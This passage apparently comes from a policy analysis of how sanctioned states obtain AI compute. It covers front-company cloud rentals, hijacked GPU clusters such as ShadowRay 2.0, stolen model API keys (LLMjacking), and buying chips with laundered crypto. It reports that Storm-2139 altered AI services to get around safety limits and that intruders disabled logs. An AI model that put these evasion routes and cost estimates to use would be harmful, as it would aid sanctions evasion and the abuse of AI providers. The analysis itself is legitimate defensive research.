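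The Wall Street Journal's summary of the case places the servers in Indonesia, which is why lawyers told the newspaper that the deal complied with the rules. Some other accounts get the location wrong, including PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, which says the servers arrived in China. That would have made this a smuggling case. INF Tech said it follows US export controls and does no military research.

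The deal might not be allowed today. The National Law Review article puts the new threshold at five racks of this type, and INF Tech had 32. Indosat would need a licence to keep serving INF Tech at that scale. If INF Tech was meant to use more than half of the data centre's computing power, BIS could also argue that Aivres had needed a licence to send the servers there.

By BIS's measure of chip power, the 32 racks equal about 5,200 H100s. They could supply the 6.8 million GPU-hours for the main stage of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training in under two months, and would suit the job because they are in one place with fast links. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned a much larger installation in Malaysia. According to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), it was working with Aolani Cloud to install about 36,000 B200s, at a possible cost of more than $2.5 billion.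 By the same measure, that many chips could complete job C, a training run at the scale of Grok 4, in about six months. No smuggling case in the court records gave one customer nearly as much computing power in one place.

Renting can also involve travel. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, to build models in data centres there. Carrying the data by hand avoids a large, noticeable transfer over the internet. Doing this would be riskier for North Korean engineers, who attract attention at any border.

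### Could a sanctioned state do the same?

INF Tech negotiated under its own name, and representatives of Fudan University, where its founder heads the AI institute, reportedly attended the talks. An Iranian or North Korean agency could not negotiate openly and would need a front company with owners, a business history and a plausible reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on computing. Indosat's chief executive said that every foreign customer, American or Chinese, goes through the same checks. The front company would have to pass those checks and probably scrutiny from Nvidia as well. Nvidia has reason to ask who the tenants are because, according to ABP Live, it has told customers that it will not sell chips to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms.

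A tenant who rents only the two H100 servers needed to run the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 looks like any small software company and falls far below the November rule's threshold. The servers draw about 20 kilowatts. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, 500 times as much.

Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies warned in a 2024 study on the Stimson Center's 38 North website that North Korea could use shell companies to rent cloud computing for military AI. He accused no provider of serving the country, according to Data Center Dynamics. He based his warning on North Korea's long experience with front companies and on its published AI research, including a wargame simulation that used reinforcement learning. One North Korean paper had a co-author associated with China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company under US financial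 restrictions. Kim wanted governments to work with cloud providers and with the organisers of academic conferences, where North Korean researchers could make useful contacts.

Kim shows that North Korea has the motive and the means to rent GPUs, but not that it has done so. The stronger evidence since then concerns hosted models, and there is still no documented case of North Korea renting a GPU cluster. This may be partly because a company that hosts a model can recognise a hacking group from its requests, while a company that rents out bare servers sees only a paying customer.

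### Accounts on hosted models

Hackers from Iran, North Korea and Russia have used American models. In February 2024 OpenAI said it had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups, one from each of these countries and two from China. The North Korean group had looked for experts on Asian defence policy and drafted text it could use in phishing. The Iranian group had asked for help with code and phishing messages, and the Russian group had researched satellite communications and radar.

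Google published a broader study of its Gemini model in January 2025. Of the state-backed hackers it identified, Iranian groups used Gemini the most, to research defence organisations and write material for their campaigns. North Koreans used it partly to draft cover letters for jobs at Western companies. These jobs earn the North Korean government money and sometimes give it access to the employer's systems. Google concluded that Gemini made these groups faster but didn't give them new abilities.

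In September 2026, Anthropic described more serious use. The group that resembled Russia's Midnight Blizzard ran phishing attacks, hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and took over WhatsApp accounts, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic said that across the operations it had disrupted in the previous eight months, AI had carried out or coordinated most of the work under human supervision, often through several agents working together. A hosted account can now do a good part of a hacking team's work, so it is more useful to a state than it was in 2024.

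These reports cover only cases that the companies detected and chose to publish, so they cannot show how many state-linked users remain undetected or which state uses hosted models most. Not every case involves renting through an intermediary, since hackers can also use stolen accounts. But the reports do show that bans on serving these countries have not stopped their hackers from using the best American models.

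For a state with no suitable chips, an account on a hosted model is the quickest way to get the best closed models, which are roughly six months ahead of open-weight ones. It is also the least private way, because asking a model to write a phishing message to a particular official reveals the target to the provider. Anthropic, for example, could tell whom the Russian-style group was targeting. A provider can warn the victims or pass what it knows to the authorities, and either may harm an intelligence service far more than losing the account. Safety filters are another obstacle, and they blocked even Hugging Face's staff.

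A state may therefore use a hosted model for tasks that reveal little, such as translating public documents or fixing ordinary code, and process stolen documents and lists of targets with an open-weight model on servers it rents or owns.

### What rented compute costs

In 2025 small specialist clouds advertised H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, while the largest providers charged up to about $7. Prices change with demand, so these are only a rough guide to late 2026. They can be checked against the INF Tech deal, for which Indosat paid about $43,000 per new Blackwell chip. That is about $1 an hour if each chip runs continuously for five years, before adding power, buildings, staff and profit. It is also less than the $50,000 or so that smugglers' customers had paid for an older H100 in 2024.

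A sanctioned state would usually pay more than the advertised price, because the intermediary wants a share and the front company costs money to set up. The cost per GPU-hour is

r × (1 + m) + F / (N × L),

where r is the advertised price, m is the intermediary's markup, F is the cost of setting up the front, N is the number of GPUs and L is the number of hours before the provider closes the account. The table leaves out the front and takes $3 as the advertised price, with a 50 percent markup in the last column. The markup is an assumption, since nobody has published what such intermediaries charge.

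| Job | GPU-hours | At $3.00 | At $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: run an open model on eight GPUs for a year | 70,000 | $210,000 | $315,000 |
| B: fine-tune 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens | 300 | $900 | $1,350 |
| Train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, main stage | 6.8 million | $20 million | $31 million |
| C: train at the scale of Grok 4 | 350 million | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |

For a small user, keeping the account open matters more than finding a cheap provider. If a front company that costs $50,000 to set up rents sixteen H100s for six months, the setup cost adds about $0.70 to the price of each GPU-hour, for a total of $5.20. If the account lasts only one month, the total is about $8.80.

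Whether renting or smuggling is cheaper depends on how much the state would use the chips. Under the assumptions used earlier, a smuggled H100 costs about $58,400 over three years, including spares and electricity. At $5.20 an hour, the same money would rent an H100 for about 11,200 hours, or 43 percent of the three years, so smuggling is cheaper only for a state that would use its chips more than that. With a direct contract at $3 an hour, the break-even point rises to 74 percent. Renting is clearly better for Job B, which needs two servers for less than a day.

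The state also has to pay without revealing itself. Monthly payments leave more records than a single purchase, and most large providers expect a bank transfer or a card in the customer's name. North Korea could use stolen cryptocurrency, but it would have to convert the funds first or find a provider that accepts cryptocurrency.

### How access ends

A tenant is at risk throughout the rental, whereas a smuggler's customer faces most of the risk before delivery. A provider that becomes suspicious can close an account within a day. The trigger might be a new sanctions listing, a failed payment, a complaint from a victim or a question from the provider's chip supplier. The November rule adds to the risk by giving data centres a reason to re-examine customers they accepted years ago.

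If the chance of losing access is 5 percent a month, a one-month job has a 95 percent chance of finishing undisturbed, but a twelve-month training run has only a 54 percent chance. The state could save its progress elsewhere and continue with another provider, but this is slow for a large model. A full checkpoint of V4-Pro would take up about 22,000 GB, at the 14 GB per billion parameters used earlier. Copying it would take about two days over a one-gigabit connection, and the state would still need to find another cluster of nearly 800 H100s to rent under a new name.

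If a server operator closes its account, a state that is only running an open-weight model can download the model again to a new server the next day and lose little except the deposit. The data left on the old server may matter more than the lost time, because the operator still has the disks and investigators can ask to see them. Investigators would learn almost nothing from a copy of GLM-5.2, but they would learn from stolen documents whom the state had been spying on. If the disks held a closed model's weights, its developer would learn that they had been stolen.

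## Breaking into other people's computers for compute

A state that hijacks compute doesn't have to deceive a supplier or pay one. But the machines' owner will lock the intruders out once it notices them, so the value of a break-in depends as much on how long it lasts as on how many chips it reaches.

### How a hijack works

Intruders first need a way to run programs on somebody else's machines. Some have used management software that an owner left open to the internet and that accepted jobs from anyone. Others have used a stolen key to a cloud account to start new servers, which were billed to the victim.

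The intruders then start their own work and hide it. They may give it the name of an ordinary system process, or leave the owner's jobs enough capacity to run normally. Sooner or later an administrator notices the load, security software flags a file, or an unexplained bill arrives. The owner stops the work and closes the opening, and the intruders look for another victim.

The cloud security company Sysdig investigated a break-in that began when an intruder stole keys from an Amazon cloud customer's public storage folder. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026) reports that the intruder was running code inside the account eight minutes later, apparently with a language model's help. The intruder tried to start a large GPU server and failed. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*,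 the intruder then started a smaller one, which cost about $32.77 an hour, and installed software for building AI models.

That type of server has eight A100s with 40 GB of memory each. At the ratio used earlier, 14 GB per billion parameters, it could fully fine-tune a model of about 23 billion parameters, a third the size of the model in job B. The intruder didn't have to share the server with the owner's jobs. But the server added nearly $800 a day to the victim's bill, which a company that watches its spending would soon question. The intruder had also set up a separate way into the server, which could have kept working after the company cancelled the stolen keys.

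### ShadowRay 2.0

The best-documented campaign against AI clusters exploited Ray, free software that divides AI jobs among many machines. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how attackers submitted their own jobs through Ray's control page, which required no password. Ray's developers had not issued a direct fix because they consider this safe on the private networks the software is meant for, but many users put it on the internet.

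Oligo Security found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand when it reported an earlier campaign in March 2024. The larger figure is a poor measure of how much compute intruders held. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. Oligo confirmed only a portion of the total as vulnerable or already hijacked, and a Ray server may have no GPU.

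The attackers mainly mined cryptocurrency. Their script measured each cluster's resources and took about 60 percent, so the owner's work could continue. They named their mining program after ordinary system services. On one A100 cluster, they occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's display showed the GPUs as idle.

The attackers faced a threat from other criminals as well as from the owners. Several groups had broken into the same clusters, where they killed each other's mining programs and blocked each other's connections. One script looked for any program, other than the attackers' own miner, that was using more than a quarter of a processor's capacity. A state's hidden AI job on such a cluster would be a natural target.

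Closing the attackers' accounts slowed them only briefly. They kept their scripts on GitLab, a site for sharing code, and hijacked machines checked it for new versions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November the attackers had moved to a similar site, GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they opened another account within two hours. Oligo thinks the operation may have begun in September 2024, 14 months earlier.

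One hijacked cluster would have cost more than $3 million a year at on-demand prices. That sounds like a great deal of AI hardware, but it comes to

$3,000,000 / 8,760 hours ≈ $342 an hour.

Oligo prices an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, so the same money would rent 86 to 114 of them. Lumelsky and Elbaz also give a figure of $4 million, which would rent 114 to 152. Epoch AI's conversion equates 100 A100s to about 32 H100s.

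Even 100 is probably too high. The cluster had more than a thousand active nodes, so the average price was at most about 34 cents per node-hour, roughly a tenth of the price of one A100. Most of the nodes therefore cannot have contained one. Much of the mining ran on ordinary processors (CPUs). The attackers' main program, XMRig, mined Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to suit CPUs, and their scripts looked for machines with at least four CPUs and later eight. In the second phase, they added a program for mining on GPUs. Counting the thousand nodes as a thousand GPUs would overestimate the stolen compute at least sixfold.

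Oligo sells software for detecting such attacks, so it gains when they look serious. Wiz, another security company, has summarized the campaign, but its summary appears to repeat Oligo's findings, so it should not count as a second source.

The intruders could reach private data as well as processors. Lumelsky and Elbaz found database passwords, customers' requests and companies' private models on hijacked machines. One server gave access to a 240 GB archive of source code, models and training data.

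### How much work a hijack delivers

The useful output of a hijack is

delivered GPU-hours = GPUs × share used × hours held × (1 − loss from restarts).

The share used and the loss from restarts together make up the single fraction u in the earlier cost formula. Suppose intruders hold 1,000 GPUs for 72 hours, use 60 percent of their capacity and lose a tenth of the work to restarts:

1,000 × 0.6 × 72 × 0.9 = 38,880.

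They get about 39,000 GPU-hours out of a theoretical 72,000. If the operation cost $90,000, as in the invented case earlier, each delivered hour would cost $2.30.

The number of hours that intruders hold the machines is the hardest part to estimate. Oligo saw one connection to a hijacked cluster stay open for 22 hours, which is a minimum because intruders can reconnect. A much longer intrusion began in February 2022, when Iranian hackers entered a US government network. The first sign of them came in April, and investigators started work on site in mid-June. The table uses these intervals with the same 60 percent share and 10 percent loss. The last column is closer to the most valuable cluster that Oligo found.

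| Time held | Where the figure comes from | 1,000 GPUs | 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 hours | one connection in ShadowRay 2.0 | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| 72 hours | the example above | 39,000 | 3,900 |
| 2 months | Iranian case, entry to first detection | 780,000 | 78,000 |
| 4 months | Iranian case, entry to on-site response | 1.6 million | 160,000 |

If the total cost stayed at $90,000 but the 1,000 GPUs were held for only 22 hours, the cost per delivered hour would rise to $7.60. The type of chip matters too. A hundred A100s held for four months would deliver the equivalent of about 49,000 H100 GPU-hours, less than the 70,000 in job A.

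Two months is probably optimistic for a heavy GPU job. The Iranian hackers were on an ordinary server, whereas a company that pays several dollars an hour for each GPU has a good reason to check what its GPUs are doing. But an AI job, unlike mining, can pass for the owner's own work. Of 65 antivirus products, 28 flagged the mining program from ShadowRay's second phase, and a miner has to keep contacting a service that collects its results. Ordinary software for running models would look much less out of place on an AI cluster.

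### Why interruptions hurt training more than mining

Cryptocurrency miners make a huge number of separate guesses at the answer to a puzzle. Each machine works alone and sends its results to a pool, which combines the work of many miners and divides the earnings. When an owner reclaims a machine, the hijacker loses little more than the guess in progress.

Inference is almost as tolerant of losing a server. Copying the 8-bit weights of GLM-5.2 to a replacement takes under two hours over a one-gigabit connection. Finding replacements is harder. Keeping one server in use for a year would take about 120 successive break-ins if each lasted 72 hours, but only six if each lasted two months. Each new server would also need enough free GPU memory. Limiting a job to 60 percent of a GPU's processing time does not help if the owner's model already fills the memory.

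Intruders could finish a small fine-tuning job in one break-in. Job B takes about 300 GPU-hours, which sixteen H100s would complete in 35 hours at the same 60 percent share and 10 percent loss. If the owner removed them after 22 hours, they could resume elsewhere if they had already copied out a checkpoint.

A large training run on hijacked GPUs would be difficult whether they were spread out or in one cluster. If 1,000 GPUs sat in 125 servers with different owners, and the hijackers kept access to each server for 72 hours on average, the run would lose a server about every 35 minutes, and the links between servers would be slow. If all 1,000 were in one cluster, the links would be fast, but a single owner could end the whole run.

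The main stage of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training, at 6.8 million GPU-hours, would require about 175 clusters of 1,000 H100s, each held for 72 hours. Using them one after another would take about 17 months. The state would also have to copy V4-Pro's 22,000 GB checkpoint into each cluster and copy the updated version out before the owner noticed. Over a one-gigabit connection, each copy would take two days, so the copying alone would take longer than the 72 hours the state held the cluster. A ten-gigabit connection would cut the total copying time to about ten hours, but 22,000 GB leaving a company's network would be conspicuous.

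Keeping to 60 percent also causes trouble, because when the owner's job slows one chip, the rest of the run has to wait for it. In mining, a slowed machine just makes fewer guesses and doesn't delay the others.

### State-linked hackers and stolen compute

In 2022 hackers sponsored by the Iranian government mined cryptocurrency on a US federal agency's network. CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* describes how they entered through a known flaw in an unpatched server and installed XMRig, the program later used in ShadowRay 2.0. They then stole passwords, created an administrator account and reached the machine that controls the network's accounts. They also set up hidden connections on several computers so they could return if they lost access to one.

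CISA and the FBI attribute the break-in to Iran's government, but the mining may have been a sideline by the hackers themselves. The server they mined on provided virtual desktops, and CISA mentions neither GPUs nor AI. Still, the case shows that hackers working for Iran have used a victim's processors for their own ends, and that they remained for about two months before anyone noticed. They were exposed by traffic to an internet address that CISA already knew to be malicious, not by the mining load.

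North Korean hackers have paid for mining power with stolen cryptocurrency. *APT43* (Plan, Ta and colleagues, 2023), a report from the security company Mandiant, attributes this to an espionage group whose targets match the priorities of North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. The newly mined coins go into a wallet the group chooses, and nothing on the blockchain, the public record of transactions, connects them to the stolen ones. According to CyberScoop's *North Korean hackers turn to ‘cloud mining’ for crypto*, the group seems to do this to avoid mixers, services that jumble many people's coins and now attract police attention.

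APT43 was laundering money, so it needed something to spend its stolen coins on. Hijacked machines would have produced clean coins without disposing of the dirty ones, so its decision to rent is weak evidence that North Korea generally prefers renting compute to hijacking it. The case is more useful as evidence of North Korea's ability to rent. APT43 has found sellers who take its cryptocurrency, and Plan and colleagues add that it has created cover identities to buy equipment and online infrastructure. Both would help it rent GPUs, although the machines in a mining service are often built only for mining and cannot run a language model.

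There appears to be no public case of a state training a model on hijacked GPUs. The closest case is the break-in at the Amazon customer, where Sysdig says the intruder started GPU servers "for model training". Sysdig's summary does not link the intruder to a government, and the one server described could have trained only a small model.

The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against large training runs than against small jobs. A large run would need many clusters, and each owner who evicted the intruders would have evidence to examine. A fine-tuning job lasting a day or two might leave little trace, and defenders mostly look for mining software. One of the three states could have run such a job without anyone reporting it.

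### Using a victim's model account

Intruders can also use a model through the victim's account, without taking over any GPUs. The best evidence of a state-linked group doing this concerns APT28. In *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), Ukraine's cyber-defence service, SSSCIP, says Russian special services control the group.

In July 2025 someone posing as a ministry representative emailed a program called LAMEHUG to Ukrainian government bodies. According to *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), by the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, the program sent written task descriptions to Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight Chinese model hosted by Hugging Face, and received Windows commands in return. It ran the commands to gather details of the computer and copy documents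 from common folders, then sent everything to the attackers. CERT-UA links the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence.

Google calls the same malware PROMPTSTEAL and lists it as seen in real operations. The security company Field Effect, summarising Google's findings, says the malware probably used stolen API tokens, the keys that let a program use an online service. If so, it reached the model through somebody else's account. The use of stolen tokens is less certain than the use of Qwen, which CERT-UA and Google both report.

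LAMEHUG needed very little compute. A 32-billion-parameter model does about 64 billion operations per token, so an efficiently used H100 would process a 1,000-token exchange in less than a second. Even one exchange from each of 10,000 infected computers might need only a few GPU-hours. The task descriptions were fixed in the program, so APT28 could have written the commands itself. It may have wanted commands that varied enough to evade security software, or it may have been experimenting. Either way, the case does not suggest that APT28 was short of GPUs.

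Criminals use stolen model access on a larger scale. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes intruders who obtain keys to cloud accounts and use hosted models at the account owner's expense. Sysdig counted 61,000 requests in three hours on 11 July 2024 and estimates that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day on the most expensive model of the time. By comparison, Oligo's $3 million cluster would have cost about $8,200 a day. Some intruders switched off the logs that record what users ask, so the victim could see that somebody had used a model but not what they had used it for.

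Sysdig also found that some thieves sell access to people in sanctioned countries or to users whom a model's provider has banned. Its only detailed example is a student at a Russian university who used Claude for a diploma project about a chatbot. Sysdig believes a bot outside Russia relayed the student's requests. The student got past the restrictions on Russian users but had no apparent connection to the government. Korean was the second most common language in the requests, at about 10 percent, but that is not evidence of North Korean use, since roughly 95 percent of the requests Sysdig analysed were for role-playing.

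Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a more organised business, a network the company calls Storm-2139. Its members collected customers' keys that were exposed online, altered the AI services to get around safety limits, and resold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, one of whom, Arian Yadegarnia, appears to live in Iran. It accuses him of controlling a website and software that the group used, along with stolen keys. Microsoft's diagram of the network also places one user in Russia.

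These are allegations in a civil lawsuit. Microsoft describes private criminals who sold sexual images and illicit access, and living in Iran does not make someone an agent of its government. Still, an Iranian agency that wanted a hosted model might be able to buy access from someone in its own country, without forming a front company or stealing a key itself. That supplier would be unstable. After a court let Microsoft seize one of the group's websites, suspected members began blaming each other in emails to Microsoft's lawyers.

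Stolen access has become more valuable since then. Okta, which sells login security, reports losses of nearly $1 million at one organisation and $600,000 at another. At the $4.50 per GPU-hour used earlier for renting through an intermediary, $1 million would pay for 220,000 GPU-hours, or more than three years of job A. The comparison is rough because a bill for a hosted model includes the developer's profit.

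People now use stolen access for hacking as well as for role-playing. Anthropic (2026) describes a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) who used stolen keys to attack several victims. The same report describes, as a separate case, a state spy who ran a campaign of similar scope. Using stolen keys would keep a state's name off the account, but the provider could still read and block its requests, and the key's owner could cancel the key after seeing the bill.

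A state can avoid the provider by using a model that someone else runs privately and has left open to the internet. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an intruder used a badly configured server like this to build an automated hacking tool. Sysdig identifies the server's software as Ollama, which people use to run open-weight models on their own machines, and cautions that the tool might have been for legitimate research. The owner of such a server may keep no record of requests and have no staff watching for misuse. But the intruder can use only the models the owner has installed, which don't include the strongest closed models.

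## What North Korea, Iran and Russia have done so far

All three states have obtained AI hardware through intermediaries, but on very different scales. Two Russian trading companies imported servers with about 8,000 H100s in five months of 2024. Iranian buyers have reportedly smuggled older chips in small batches and paid triple the normal price. The chips that South Korean analysts have identified in North Korean research went on sale between 2016 and 2018.

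### North Korea's chips and models

North Korea's known aims do not require a frontier model. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes a government that favours cheap tools with outsized effects and treats AI as one of them. Sang-bae Kim's newspaper column *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* points to hacking and drones. Kim Jong Un has repeatedly ordered work on AI-enabled drones since 2024. In October 2026 the country demonstrated drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles fitted with small AI models. Such displays are partly propaganda and do not show how well the models work.

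The best evidence about North Korea's hardware comes from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean research institute with ties to that country's intelligence service. For a June 2026 study, its analysts looked for mentions of hardware in papers that North Korean scientists had published in international journals from 2023 to 2026. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises the study. The scientists had used Nvidia's Tesla P100, a server GPU; its GeForce RTX 2070, a graphics card for home computers; and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a phone chip. Their work included face recognition, speech synthesis and tracking objects in video.

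Some press reports name a different graphics card. U.Today's *Banned GPUs Help North Korea Expand Crypto Heists* (2025), citing the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, calls it the "GeForce RTX 2700". This is probably a typo for the RTX 2070, since Nvidia has no RTX 2700. Segye Ilbo's *국가안보전략연구원 “北 연구자들 엔비디아 GPU 다수 활용...군사용 전용 가능성*, a Korean account of an earlier INSS study from November 2025, gives no model number.

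These chips are of little use for large language models. An H100 is rated for about 47 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a P100. A P100 has at most 16 GB of memory, so the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 would need 35 P100s. An RTX 2070 has 8 GB. By the memory formula used earlier for GLM-5.2, that is enough for a model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each, which could translate text or draft simple emails.

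North Korea's use of old chips is also poor evidence that it can get new ones. The October 2022 chip controls don't cover the P100 because it is far too slow, so Chinese dealers can trade it freely, and only the embargo on North Korea makes it illegal to send one there. INSS thinks the hardware came from second-hand markets or through third countries, but this is an inference. Some authors may have used a foreign partner's machines, since INSS reports that North Korea has sent AI researchers to Russia.

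The papers could also understate what the country has, because a military laboratory with H100s would have good reason not to disclose them. INSS cautiously concludes that North Korea has at least some research servers and consumer graphics cards, but not necessarily any large computing facility.

There is better evidence that North Korea uses open-weight models. 24 Kanal's *Хакери Північної Кореї автоматизували свої атаки за допомогою ШІ* relays a Reuters report from August 2026 about Kimsuky, a state espionage group that overlaps with APT43. The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs that run models on the user's own machines. The group also had software that searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to a model. Genians says this would let the group work on stolen files without sending them to an outside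 company.

The discovery does not show how much computing power Kimsuky has, because all three programs can run small models on an ordinary computer. Kimsuky also had Cursor, a coding tool that normally relies on hosted models, so it may use hosted models for code and private ones for sensitive documents.

North Korea also has an official chatbot. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* reports that Kim Il Sung University developed it with a smartphone company and presented it at a national technology exhibition in 2026. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English, and a filter screens out other subjects. New Atlas thinks the developers probably adapted an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, although a banner at the exhibition implied that North Korea had developed its own. Neither New Atlas nor 38 North,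 its source, knows what hardware the chatbot runs on. 38 North expects North Korea's lack of large data centres to limit its use of more advanced models.

### North Korea's suppliers

INSS believes North Korea gets GPUs through a network centred on China. According to Segye Ilbo, the network includes private Chinese brokers, paper companies registered in third countries, and shippers and financial channels in Southeast Asia, and it uses cryptocurrency for payment. INSS warns that North Korea will find advanced GPUs easier to buy as the black market serving China grows. That is plausible, but Segye Ilbo's account does not identify any specific shipments.

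North Korea's wider smuggling is much better documented. In a RAND study, *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks*, Mallory, Geneson and colleagues (2025) mapped its networks using 12 years of reports by a UN panel of experts. They found sanctions evasion in close to 140 countries, with China and Russia accounting for just over half of the activity detected between 2010 and 2022. They also identified the people and organisations most useful to sanction. Authorities had sanctioned fewer than a third of those in transport and procurement.

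These networks bring in fuel, luxury goods and restricted technology, so they could move a couple of servers. Finding someone willing to sell H100s is probably harder than transporting them.

Russia is a less likely source of chips for North Korea. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* reports that the agreement the two countries signed in June 2024 includes cooperation on AI. But Russia is short of GPUs itself, so it has more reason to offer training, joint research or battlefield experience.

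North Korean hackers also have long-term access to other people's computers. *Hidden Enablers*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how they planted hidden access tools in networks in Cambodia, Thailand and Indonesia. They use these machines to conceal operations and prepare further attacks. The paper does not mention GPUs, so it is evidence that North Korea has the skills hijacking requires, not that it has hijacked AI compute.

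### From stolen coins to GPU time

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also holds responsible for the $1.5 billion Bybit theft of February 2025. The analysis firms TRM Labs and Chainalysis had named the group within a day of the theft.

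North Korea denies involvement, according to Protos' *US seizes $1.2 billion frozen after North Korean Binance hack*. On the day of the FBI's statement, President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea," according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance*. The Justice Department later repeated the FBI's accusation when it announced its seizures.

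TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts North Korea's crypto thefts since 2017 at $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026. The income is very uneven. CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* cites a TRM figure of only $643 million for the first half of 2026, down from about $1.7 billion a year earlier. Estimates also differ. TRM's figures imply $5.4 billion by the end of 2025, while Chainalysis had counted about $6.75 billion by then, according to Dawn's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2bn in 2025* (2025).

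North Korea cannot spend all of this. Much of the Binance money was in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a fixed value, which their issuers can freeze. TRM reports that these issuers and the body that oversees Arbitrum, a blockchain network, froze nearly $2.7 billion. By 12 November the US government had court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it, according to The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026). On 23 November the US Department of Justice announced in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) that it was seeking permanent forfeiture of over $1.1 billion, as part of an effort to help Binance recover its losses.

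TRM estimated that the thieves still held $2.4 billion at the end of October, in coins that have no issuer to freeze them. To use this money, they have to hide where it came from. The FBI has published 628 addresses that it wants cryptocurrency businesses to block. The Korea Times reports that the thieves are moving coins through exchanges, mixers and bridges (services that transfer value from one blockchain to another).

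*When Crypto Theft Becomes State Policy* describes Chainalysis's finding that North Korean groups take about 45 days to launder stolen cryptocurrency and rely heavily on Chinese-language services. On that schedule, the Binance thieves would finish in mid-December 2026. They may take longer because the sum is larger than the entire Bybit theft and many more investigators are watching it.

The state then has to find a seller or data centre that will deal with its front company and preferably accepts cryptocurrency. INSS describes such payments in the GPU network, and APT43 has paid for mining power with cryptocurrency. But the seller takes a risk too, because an exchange may later recognise the coins and freeze them.

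The number of chips that stolen money could buy is

chips = S × k × a / P,

where S is the value of the coins that nobody has frozen, k is the fraction left after laundering, a is the share that the government spends on AI hardware, and P is the price of a chip that arrives. Suppose half of the $2.4 billion survives laundering, 1 percent of that goes on AI, and each H100 costs $100,000. North Korea could then buy 120 H100s, or fifteen servers. The 780 that would train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a year would take 6.5 percent.

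The values of k and a are guesses, and nuclear weapons and missiles compete for the same money. But k and a barely affect whether North Korea could afford a small purchase. At $100,000 a chip, the two servers that run the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 would cost $1.6 million, less than a thousandth of the value of the unfrozen coins. North Korea also has income from IT workers abroad, who earn up to $600 million a year under false identities, according to a UN estimate cited by CSIS.

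A shortage of electricity would not prevent such a purchase either. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (윤, 2025), a South Korean academic article, lists energy among North Korea's structural limits, along with weak hardware and a lack of data caused by its closed networks. Limited energy would constrain a large data centre, but 120 H100s would draw only about 150 kilowatts.

### Iran

Iran's AI funding falls far short of its goals. According to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips*, from December 2025, the government wants Iran to be among the world's ten leading AI powers by 2032. Early statements included a figure of $20 billion in investment, but the government had earmarked only $115 million, about 0.6 percent of that amount.

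Iran's clearest gains have been military. Sources linked to the Revolutionary Guard told The National that Ababil-5 and Mohajer-6 drones now carry missiles that use AI for targeting. The Guard operates these weapons itself and has published no details. Even if the claims are true, they are weak evidence about Iran's access to large GPUs, because a chip that recognises targets has to be small enough to fit in the weapon.

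Iranian buyers have turned to grey markets for larger chips. The National reports that they have paid three times the global price for GPUs, but it does not name a buyer or say which chips they bought. Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute, told the newspaper that Iran can smuggle "small batches of legacy chips". The high price may therefore apply mostly to older hardware.

If Iran did pay triple for H100s, each would cost about $105,000, based on the $35,000 per chip in the Lui purchase order. Over three years, that comes to about $5.70 per delivered GPU-hour under the assumptions used earlier for smuggled chips. The full $115 million budget would buy about 1,100 H100s, enough to complete a training run like V4-Pro's in well under a year, but it also has to cover salaries, buildings and the rest of the programme.

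The routes of this trade are less certain than its existence. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) cites a European Union report that names the United Arab Emirates as Iran's main source of imported AI hardware, with China, Turkey and India also supplying some. The report is about surveillance and repression, so the hardware probably includes much besides GPUs.

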